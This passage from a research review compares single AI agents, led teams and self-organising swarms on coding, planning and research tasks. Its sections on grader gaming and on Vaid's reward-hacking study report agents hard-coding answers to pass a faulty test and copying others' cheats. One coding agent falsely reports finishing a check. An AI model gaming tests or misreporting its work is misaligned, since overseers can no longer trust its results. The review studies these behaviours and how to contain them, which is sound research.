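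Ruan and colleagues also examined whether messages helped. In several tasks, the messages an agent had received predicted its next action better than what it could see. But the final score was generally more closely related to physical behaviour, such as pushing together, than to message content. Pursuit and Synchronization were partial exceptions. In Pursuit, the best single predictor of the score was the share of digits in messages, possibly because agents were sharing coordinates. In Synchronization, it was message length. These are correlations, but they suggest that agents can influence each other's actions a good deal without improving the result.

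### Synergy and useful coordination

Synergy isn't necessarily good for a group. In the crash example, two agents might each change one setting without knowing about the other's change. Whether the run crashes depends entirely on the combination, so the synergy is as high as it can be, even though the agents are interfering with each other. Synergy is also fragile, because if two agents each hold half of what the group needs and one stops, the other's half is useless. Redundant agents can replace each other, which may be worth some duplication in a run that lasts for days.

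Agents can also look coordinated because they run on the same model, as with the identical branch names in Anthropic's experiment. In the guessing game, ten copies that all receive the message "too low" will probably all raise their guesses. This should produce redundancy, since identical agents have nothing different to contribute, but Riedl and Rosas list shared cues, trends over time and small samples among the causes of false synergy. Shuffling the data removes some of these effects. A more direct test would be to cut the channel through which agents influence each other, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did with their memory stores. In the guessing game, this could be done by giving each agent the feedback from a different group.

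It is harder to say whether findings from small games apply to long research runs. In the game, every agent produces one number per round, and each round resembles the last. A research agent might read a paper, rewrite some code and then spend three hours on one experiment. An analyst would have to choose which of these actions to compare, and whether to look for effects on the next experiment or the next day's work. A full decomposition also becomes impractical with six or more agents because the number of terms grows so fast, so Riedl analyzed only pairs and triplets, which can miss patterns involving more agents. Researchers have also collected network records of who built on whose work in coding teams, and these may be easier to interpret.

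Riedl and Rosas also caution that synergy in a record doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the system. They recommend varying the suspected cause at random, as Riedl did with the prompts. In research swarms, the obvious thing to vary is how much of the structure the designer assigns.

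## Experiments comparing assigned structure with self-organisation

Researchers testing whether a leader helps would ideally give the same tasks, model and budget to a single agent, a team with a leader and a team of peers. Several experiments come close to this, but their results conflict.

### Five arrangements with matched budgets

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked in parallel without communicating, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a lead agent split the task, checked the parts and combined them. In decentralised teams, peers debated for several rounds to reach a consensus. Hybrid teams had a lead agent but also let the other agents exchange some messages. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts, and a budget averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

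The researchers ran up to nine models on six benchmarks, which gave 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. For five of the benchmarks, the table shows a single agent's success rate and how much higher or lower the teams scored relative to it.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
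| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −42% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3% | −5% | −15% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line jobs, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19% worse. Across all the experiments, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average.

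Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are separate. One agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent combines their findings. By contrast, a single agent can craft a stone wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned looking up the recipe to one agent, checking the inventory to another and crafting to a third. The first two jobs were pointless, since looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory, but the messages about them used up tokens.

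Kim and colleagues also report "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, compared with 1 for a single agent. These factors are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't show that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes, so they are weaker evidence for having a leader check the work than they seem. The difference in failed tasks is far smaller. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so independent agents failed 1.18 times as often (63.0% compared with 53.4%). The factors also didn't significantly predict success once the researchers took other measures of coordination into account (p = 0.66).

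The token budgets may have been less equal than intended. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same success rate, yet Kim and colleagues report that single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. If both figures are right, the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens. The extra tokens would have favoured the teams, so the imbalance doesn't weaken the evidence for using one agent.

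From these results, the researchers built a formula that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It explains about 37% of the variation in success among combinations held back for testing (R² = 0.373). A version with only ability, tools and number of agents explains 36%, so the coordination measures add very little. The formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back combinations, but these came from the same six benchmarks used to build it. Its predictions of success rates are much less reliable on a new benchmark.

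The study also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule fits the crafting and bug-fixing results but not the office tasks, where decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The statistical effect behind the rule is also uncertain because there are only six benchmarks.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were short. A single agent needed about seven turns per task, whereas Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days. The results are therefore better evidence about which tasks can be divided than about how today's models would perform in a long research run.

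### The case for one agent

A single agent has access to all its own decisions, which matters most when the parts of a task have to fit together. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested this by having pairs of coding agents add two features to the same program. Each agent was given only its own feature's description and worked on its own copy of the code, but could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. All the features were compatible, but in 77% of the 652 tasks the reference solutions for the two features edited the code in conflicting ways.

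Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half as often as a single agent that added both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks where pairs did unusually well, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Every agent could take up to 100 actions, and raising the limit brought no improvement, so the teams weren't short of steps.

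The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly improve the success rate. One pair agreed which lines each agent would edit but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. In another pair, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing. Its partner couldn't see that agent's copy of the code and relied on the report. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of the failures to agents that disregarded what their partner had told them, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication.

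Newer models have not removed the problem. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with four existing multi-agent systems on 48 business and software tasks, each with three to ten substantial, interdependent parts. All the systems had the same token limit for each task. With GPT-6 Luna, the single agent achieved 17.7% of the goals on average, while three of the multi-agent systems achieved between 5% and 10%. In one of these, 39 of 48 inspections disagreed with the allocations they were supposed to follow, although each worker's result was consistent on its own.

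The fourth system, Meta-Team, achieved 22.6% of the goals, more than the single agent. With DeepSeek-Flash its lead was smaller, at 23.9% against the single agent's 21.9%. Meta-Team had adapted its teams on separate practice tasks before the test, which may explain some of its lead. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per system and model, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. The results support using one agent over most of these teams, but no system, including the single agent, completed more than three of the 48 tasks.

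A single agent can also do better when several people want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used four environments, three of which make up the MAMUBench benchmark. In one environment, researchers share an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. For example, four researchers have 92 jobs needing 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the value of the best possible selection.

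A single Claude Opus 5 agent scored 64%. Teams of Opus 5 agents scored 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. As teams grew, more of their agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. A shortage of tokens for the agents doesn't explain these results. In one run through MAMUBench, the Opus 5 teams with messages processed about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens used across all arrangements.

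### The case for a leader

The same shared-budget setup also provides some of the best evidence for having a leader. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Teams with either kind of lead did better than leaderless teams at every size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent, though the largest teams didn't. Because a lead that could only give advice also helped, the leaderless teams probably needed a lead to set priorities more than to enforce them.

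However, the leads had instructions to maximise the total value of the completed work, so the experiment changed the agents' goal along with the structure. Another environment makes it easier to separate these two changes. Four agents each want to get a bug fix into a program before a release deadline, but there is not enough time to test all the fixes. Leaderless teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a single agent. Teams reached 97% when they had a lead, knew the release manager's order of priority and dropped the least important fix. But Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the order. In this case the agents needed a common ranking, which did not have to come from a lead.

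Assigning a leader also doesn't help if the leader repeats the mistake that caused the failure. In a third environment, agents arranged meals and trips for groups in which one member had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The agents often confirmed the booking before a message about the request had reached them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs and allowed only a lead agent to confirm. The request was met in 47% of these reruns, compared with 46% without any change. When the booking system blocked confirmation until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73%.

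In programming, a leader can help combine the parts. CooperBench (2026), a later report on the same coding benchmark, describes teams in which a lead agent merged the work. The agents' changes conflicted in 79% of cases, and the lead turned most of these conflicts into programs that passed the tests. But 87% of the remaining failures were broken or incomplete merges, so the team depended heavily on one agent getting this step right. When peers copied each other's code directly, both submitted the same changes in 32% of cases, with one of the two features missing.

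### The case for self-organisation

On this benchmark, peers have since caught up with teams that have a lead. *Relic* (2026) presents a system in which two agents each own one feature and neither is permanently in charge. It succeeded on 371 of 469 tasks (79.1%), compared with 74.4% for the best published team with a lead and 59.1% for the best earlier peers. In a smaller test that used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout, ordinary peers solved 13 of 47 tasks, a single agent solved 26 and the peers in *Relic* solved 28. Better organisation more than doubled the peers' success without a permanent leader, but a difference of two tasks doesn't show that they were better than one agent.

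Dochkina offers the broadest evidence for letting agents choose their own roles, from an experiment covering eight models, eight protocols and teams of 4 to 256 agents. She reports 25,000 tasks, although the three series listed in the paper add up to about 20,810. The most successful protocol was Sequential, in which agents take turns in a fixed order but choose their own roles.

The main results come from two separate tests. In the first, 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on tasks with several phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Sequential scored 0.875, 14% more than the 0.767 for a team under a central coordinator. Two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, showed similar gains of about 12%. The second test was a pilot with eight agents running on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Sequential scored 0.724, the central coordinator scored 0.640, and fully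 autonomous agents that all chose their roles at once scored 0.503. Sequential therefore beat full autonomy by 44%, and the coordinator beat it by 27%.

These percentages depend on how Dochkina measured quality. Another AI model rated each answer from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the score was the total divided by 16. A score of 0.875 therefore means 14 points, and 0.767 means about 12.3. Even the worst possible answer gets 4 points. If the scale started at zero, the advantage over the coordinator would be 21% instead of 14%, and the advantage over full autonomy would be 87% instead of 44%. The difference in points is more informative, and for the coordinator it is less than 2 out of 16.

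The scores may also be a poor measure of quality. No human checked them, and the tasks were artificial, so nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked. Dochkina acknowledges that AI judges may prefer longer answers. That could favour Sequential, in which each agent builds on a growing body of finished text. In another test, with assigned structures, the judge gave teams of GPT-4.1-mini 0.971 and teams of the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689. Dochkina suggests that rigid structures hold strong models back, but the judge may also have rewarded something other than quality.

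The finding that weaker models need more structure comes from a further comparison with eight agents. When agents could choose their own roles instead of being assigned them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher and GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. But GLM-5 was one of the models that did better under Sequential than under a coordinator. Weaker models may therefore benefit from a fixed order of turns without needing a coordinator to assign their roles.

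On the simplest tasks, quality barely rose between teams of 64 agents (0.964) and teams of 256 (0.967), and about 45% of the agents in the largest teams did not take part. Both scores are near the maximum, which left almost no room for improvement. The smallest team Dochkina tested had four agents, so the experiment can't show whether any team did better than a single agent.

### Swarms that built a game

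In a test more like a long engineering project, Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. The baseline prompt was an instruction to form teams and work together. A second prompt listed the kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. Under a third, one agent was the chief executive and the others were to take assignments from it.

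The prompts made little difference. Under all three, the games ran at speeds unsuitable for people and had confusing interfaces and steep learning curves. This doesn't show that leadership is useless, because even a helpful leader may not visibly improve the result if none of the swarms can make a good game. An agent appointed chief executive also may not give sensible assignments or recognise what makes a game enjoyable.

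Anthropic used two measures of how the agents worked together. The merge rate is the share of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that had become part of the main program by the end. Code sharing measures how much an agent worked on files that others had also written. It is the average proportion of each file written by other agents, weighted by the agent's own share of the file. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18, because it mostly worked on its own file. An agent that wrote 10% of each file would score 0.9.

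The model mattered much more than the prompt. Swarms of 80 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but few were merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had high merge rates, but mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of code sharing.

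Keeping to separate files is a reasonable way to manage dependencies, and human programmers do it too, but it only works if someone has made sure that the files fit together. Neither measure shows whether they do, since a swarm could merge every change and still produce an unplayable game.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how far the tasks can be divided. Chen and colleagues examined 50 tasks from each of several popular benchmarks, including two that Kim and colleagues had used. Of the sampled tasks, 98% in SWE-bench Verified, which covers bug fixing, and 74% in Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line jobs, consisted of a single or mostly sequential piece of work. A team has little to divide in such tasks, so its poor results on them are weak evidence of how it would perform on larger projects.

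But dividing a task isn't enough when the parts depend on each other. In financial analysis, agents can finish their parts separately and a lead agent can combine them. When two agents change the same program, each may need to know what the other is doing while they work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the search for security flaws was easier to divide than either of these tasks. Lowering the loss falls between that search and the shared program, because agents can test ideas separately but the settings interact.

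Stronger models generally cope better with working in a group. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests teams that plan physical tasks. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The small model InternVL3.5-8B dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%, while GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 remained fairly stable. However, stronger models also do better alone, so the gap between one agent and a team won't necessarily close. Ability also doesn't ensure that any agent takes responsibility. In the shared-budget experiment, only 25% of GPT-5.6-sol agents in teams of sixteen ever acted.

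Some of the experiments also varied how much information each agent had. In the coding tests, the single agent could read both feature descriptions, while each member of a pair could read only one. The agent serving several users likewise saw everyone's requests. These comparisons therefore measure the combined effect of splitting up information and using several agents. They are realistic if the information would be divided anyway, for example because it belongs to different people. They may exaggerate the disadvantage of using several agents if a designer could give every agent the full description.

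*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes a design that separates some of these effects by comparing one agent doing the whole job, two agents taking turns in the same workspace, and two agents working in parallel. In some versions, the agents can also check their code against the final tests, which shows whether two parts that work separately still fail when combined.

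Dochkina's comparison of Sequential with a coordinator has a similar problem. Sequential may have scored higher because its agents chose their own roles, or because they could build on finished work. The coordinator's workers all worked at the same time, so they couldn't build on each other's finished work.

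## Experiments on what agents can see of one another

A team's structure usually determines what its members can see, so comparisons like Dochkina's can't show whether structure or visibility made the difference. Other experiments test visibility more directly. They suggest that agents that see all of each other's work can settle on one solution too early, but also that a decisive fact can stay with a single agent, which never mentions it or fails to persuade the others.

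### Agents that act alike without copying

The branch name that 18 of 30 agents picked is one of several cases in which Anthropic saw copies of a model make the same choice. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in another swarm to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile its own source code.

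To tell shared defaults apart from copying, a researcher needs to know what agents would do in isolation. If a model picks a certain branch name 60% of the time when it works alone, an average of 18 out of 30 copies will pick it without any contact. Only a clearly higher share would suggest that they copied each other. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) separates the defaults that copies of a model share from the precedent set by others' visible choices, and finds that copies' choices matched less often in swarms that mixed two models.

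Hiding agents from each other doesn't prevent this kind of sameness and can make its effects worse. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a limited-capacity system and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents started background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. This may work for one agent on a quiet system, but it fails when every agent does it. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

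Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing the queue. But the agents that built ray tracers and compilers could already communicate, and those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Agents may need different starting points as well as a way to talk, which is one reason some long research runs give each agent its own direction.

### When every agent sees every result

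*Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* (Bakker, 2026) is the most direct test of visibility. Swarms of 32 coding agents worked on a hard optimisation problem from ALE-Bench, a benchmark that scores programs by how good their solutions are. Each agent could see the attempts and scores of all the others in some runs, and of only three or six others in the rest. Bakker changed nothing else, but ran each condition only three or four times because every agent wrote about a million tokens per run.

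Bakker tracked program lineages, each consisting of a program and the later versions that agents derived from it. Under full visibility, agents copied the best program they could see, and over half of them converged on one lineage about twice as fast as in a sparse network. This lineage was only slightly ahead of the others when the agents committed to it, so small early differences probably determined which one they chose. Performance then levelled off on the held-out tests, whose cases are separate from those the agents use to score their own work.

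In a sparse network, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, a good solution takes longer to reach everyone. If each of 32 agents has three two-way links, a new program can reach at most 3 agents in the first step, 6 more in the second and 12 more in the third, for a total of 21. It therefore needs at least four steps to reach all 31 other agents. With six links per agent it needs at least two, and with full visibility only one. The extra steps leave time for a distant agent's program to overtake the early leader.

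After the fully visible swarms had stalled, the sparse networks gained 5 to 16 times as much as they did on the held-out tests. This ratio can exaggerate the difference in final scores because it counts only the gains made after the fully visible swarms had almost stopped improving. For example, if both kinds of swarm had already gained 200 points and the fully visible one then gained 1 more, the sparse one would gain another 5 to 16, making its total gain only 2% to 7% larger.

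The result on grader gaming is better supported. Grader gaming means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure, for example by fitting a program to quirks of the scoring cases. Once one agent in a fully visible swarm began to do this, nearly all the others quickly copied it, and over 90% of the resulting gains disappeared on the held-out tests. Gaming spread in all four fully visible runs but in only one of the 13 runs with sparse networks. If visibility made no difference, the chance that the five runs where gaming spread would include all four fully visible ones would be about 1 in 476. These runs can't show how large the effect would be on other problems.

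Fully visible swarms still converged early when Bakker prevented gaming, so gaming doesn't explain the early convergence. A smaller set of runs with a different model and problem showed the same pattern.

Bakker's sparse networks still shared a good deal, so the experiment doesn't support isolating agents. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) compared agents that shared a directory with agents that worked independently. In packing shapes into a small area, a team of four scored 0.922, while the best of four independent agents scored 0.893. On another task, the team compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, while the best independent agent got it to 3,160.

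On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents. If each independent attempt had a 5% chance of success, for example, at least one of five would succeed 23% of the time, and at least one of twenty 64% of the time. A team of five would therefore reach about 64%. The advantage grew with the size of the team, which suggests that a medium open to everyone doesn't always hold larger groups back. But Park and colleagues didn't compare full with partial visibility, so a sparse network might have done better still. They also caution that independent agents may do better when compute is limited or progress has no clear measure.

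### A shortcut in the shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how much a single visible example of gaming matters. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code for specific test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass by writing such code.

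Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. An automatic system labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

This gap probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The teams' records came from live teammates, so an agent was more likely to see a cheat if its team had a problem on which agents often cheat. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. The later figure of 4% may be so low partly because the records without cheating came from problems on which few agents would cheat anyway.

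Vaid therefore also planted records, which allowed a comparison on the same problems:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example was enough to change most agents' behaviour, though the size of the effect varied. GPT-5.6 Luna's starting rate of cheating was high because Vaid told the agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told this. Without that statement, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. The cheating that began because of the acceptance rule then spread through the shared record.

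Agents that see a cheat in the record may copy it because the system accepted it, or because it shows them how to pass an otherwise impossible test. The evidence supports both explanations. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so acceptance matters. But rejected cheats also spread. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat with its label also cheated. In the one experiment where Vaid reports on the code itself, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents had picked up the idea without pasting the program.

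Warnings worked better before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

Vaid also planted a persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six others. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule. Gaming can therefore spread through a network with six neighbours per agent, although such a network mostly contained it in Bakker's swarms.

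The results also depend heavily on the model, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) found no copying in 200 informal runs of Anthropic's coding agent. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied a teammate's gaming in up to 85% of cases and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%, so developers can't assume that a model is safe because of which company made it.

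Vaid's tasks also gave agents no honest way to get their code accepted. In the loss-lowering job, an agent can raise its score by finding a real improvement, so it may be less tempted to copy a shortcut. The temptation may grow towards the end of a run, when real improvements are harder to find.

### Facts that stay with one agent

Seeing too little of what others know causes a different problem. Suppose four agents have to choose between training methods X and Y. All four know the same two advantages of Y. X has four advantages, but each agent knows a different one. Each agent therefore knows more advantages of Y than of X, although the group as a whole knows more advantages of X. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

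Discussion doesn't automatically solve the problem. If each agent mentions one of its three facts at random, each advantage of Y has an 80% chance of coming up, because all four agents could mention it, while each advantage of X has only a 33% chance, because only one agent could. The discussion will therefore tend to confirm what the agents already believed.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions of this kind, such as whom to hire or which property to buy. The agents discussed two options and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in combining the facts.

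Four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time. Most of the groups were therefore close to chance or below it, as expected when the evidence they share points the wrong way. Anthropic compares the result with human groups, in which people either don't mention facts that only they know or don't press them once a consensus has formed. The published success rates don't show which of these the agents did more often. A prompt to list all private facts might help if agents aren't mentioning them, but probably won't if the other agents ignore those facts.

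Agents also cannot simply trust whoever disagrees with the group. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The agent could have identified the liar by comparing the scouts' reports, which overlapped. When only one agent knows a fact, others can check it only by going back to the source or rerunning the experiment.

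### Exchanging information without combining it

Agents can also talk a lot and still get the answer wrong. *Silo-Bench* splits the data for a calculation equally among 2 to 100 agents and lets them decide what to send and to whom. In the easiest of its 30 tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent can process its own data and report one result. In the middle group, such as calculating a running total, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other.

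The benchmark's 1,620 experiments cover every combination of task, team size, model and communication method, with three models and three methods. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3 8.2%. DeepSeek's rate fell from 62% on the easiest tasks to 12% on the hardest, where no team of 50 or more agents succeeded. The models date from 2025, and the policy that Zou and colleagues trained in 2026 did much better on the benchmark.

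The difficulty of the calculations explains little of this. Teams of two GPT-OSS-120B agents had a success rate 15% to 49% lower than that of a single agent that received all the data, depending on the type of task. For teams of 50, the success rate was 80% to 100% lower on the two harder types. The agents found sensible communication patterns, such as sending everything to one agent, but their prompts included hints about the structure of the task.

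The benchmark's designers conclude that agents collect enough information but fail to combine it. They cite DeepSeek's results on the easiest tasks, where it averaged 88% for partial correctness but 62% for success. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the partial score on these tasks counts agents whose answers were close to correct, and an agent could get close without having received every teammate's data. Checking whether each agent's history contained all the necessary numbers before it answered would distinguish missing information from faulty reasoning.

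Small losses add up when an agent needs information from every other agent. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) consider groups in which each agent holds one piece of information. If each transfer to a given agent succeeds independently 95% of the time, that agent has an 86% chance of receiving everything in a group of four but only a 46% chance in a group of sixteen. Raising the chance to 90% in the larger group would require each transfer to succeed 99.3% of the time. A transfer includes sending, reading and correctly recording the information, so an unread message counts as a failure.

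Jha and colleagues show that training can make these transfers more reliable. Each agent received a private number, and at least one agent had to submit the complete list in order. The researchers trained a small model in teams of four and gave every member the same reward, based on whether the team succeeded and how many tokens it used. Agents chose when to send messages, read them or wait. In teams of eight, the trained agents solved over 25 times as many problems as the best alternative, which must therefore have solved less than 4%.

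The prompt explained that agents had to share their numbers and included example messages, so the training mainly taught them to share reliably. Agents rewarded only for their own success learned to cooperate less well. In a second task, the agents searched a maze-like tree of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Communication cut repeated work by nearly half and raised the success rate by up to 9.4 percentage points over the best of the same number of agents working independently.

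### What to share, with whom and when

These results suggest treating solutions differently from facts. Agents are likely to copy a complete program with a high score, so in a large swarm it may be better to show it to only a few others. A fact should reach the agents that have to combine it with other facts. For example, if a training run crashed because of a memory setting, hiding this from most of the swarm will lead more agents to repeat the mistake.

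When every agent sends its facts to all the others, the number of messages grows quickly. If each of sixteen agents sends one message to all the others, they have 240 messages to read between them. If fifteen report to one collector, there are only 15, but everything then depends on the collector. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, prove that a sparse network can combine all the agents' information when each agent hears from two others, but that hearing from one may not be enough. Their result assumes simple statistical predictors in a carefully designed network, so it may not hold for language models passing on summaries. The channel also matters for language models, which had lower success with shared files than with messages in most of the comparisons in *Silo-Bench*.

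The label on shared work also matters. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents' warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. If agents can submit as often as they like and see the exact score each time, they may fit their programs to the hidden tests too. It would be safer to tell them only whether the code passed and to keep another set of tests for the end. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid didn't test this.

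There is less evidence on timing. Bakker varied whom agents could see but not when, so the experiment doesn't show whether closing a forum for the first few hours would help. Asking agents to state their private facts before anyone proposes an answer should make a false consensus less likely, but Anthropic didn't vary the order of discussion.

The five agents in the loss-lowering job may not need any restrictions. Each would see four others, about as many as in Bakker's sparse networks, and Park and colleagues' teams of four did well with a shared directory. But a new script could reach the whole team in one step, leaving no distant agents to pursue something else. A cautious arrangement would post measurements and causes of crashes immediately but keep complete scripts private for the first few hours. Researchers could test this by showing every agent in a large swarm all the measurements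 and varying only how many of the others' scripts it can see.

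## Long research runs directed by a lead agent

A lead agent controls much of what the other agents see, because it writes their instructions and reads their reports. In a long run, it repeatedly splits the goal into parts, writes a brief for each part, decides which earlier findings to pass on, and starts the subagents. After each round, it combines their reports and then starts more subagents, reassigns failed work, or stops.

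### How delegation works and where it goes wrong

In June 2025, Anthropic described an early system of this kind in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which recommends that every brief contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early briefs were much shorter. When a lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one researched the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both researched supply chains in 2025. A better brief would have given each subagent a period and a part of the industry.

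The subagents' reports can also leave out information the lead needs. Suppose one of these subagents finds that delivery times have fallen from 26 weeks to 12, but only for memory chips. If it reports only that delivery times have more than halved, the lead may conclude that the shortage is over, although carmakers are still waiting for other chips. The lead can't easily notice the mistake, because the source is in the subagent's history, not the lead's.

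In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having subagents return citations and remaining uncertainties with their findings. Another instance of the same model then checks whether the report covers the brief and has evidence for its claims. This should catch careless summaries, though probably not misunderstandings that all copies of the model share.

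How the lead divides the work also affects how long the group takes. Wu and colleagues measure this with the critical path, which is the number of steps the lead takes plus, for each batch of subagents, the number taken by the slowest one:

C = N(lead) + Σ max N(subagent).

If the lead takes 5 steps and three subagents take 10, 10 and 40, the critical path is 45 steps, compared with 65 if one agent did everything in sequence. Dividing the subagents' work evenly, 20 steps each, would shorten the critical path to 25. A fourth subagent helps only if it takes over part of the longest job. The length of the critical path doesn't show whether the work was useful, since three subagents that each spent 20 steps on identical searches would also have a critical path of 25.

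On *SwarmBench*, the 2026 benchmark for lead agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

### Anthropic's research system of 2025

Anthropic's system used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. The lead saved its plan to a separate memory in case its history outgrew the context window, and it usually started three to five subagents at a time. The system was asked to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, and it found them by dividing the search among subagents. A single agent, which searched slowly and one step at a time, failed to find them.

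Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic therefore added rules to the lead agent's prompt: use one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests finding obscure facts on the web. However, switching to a newer model improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

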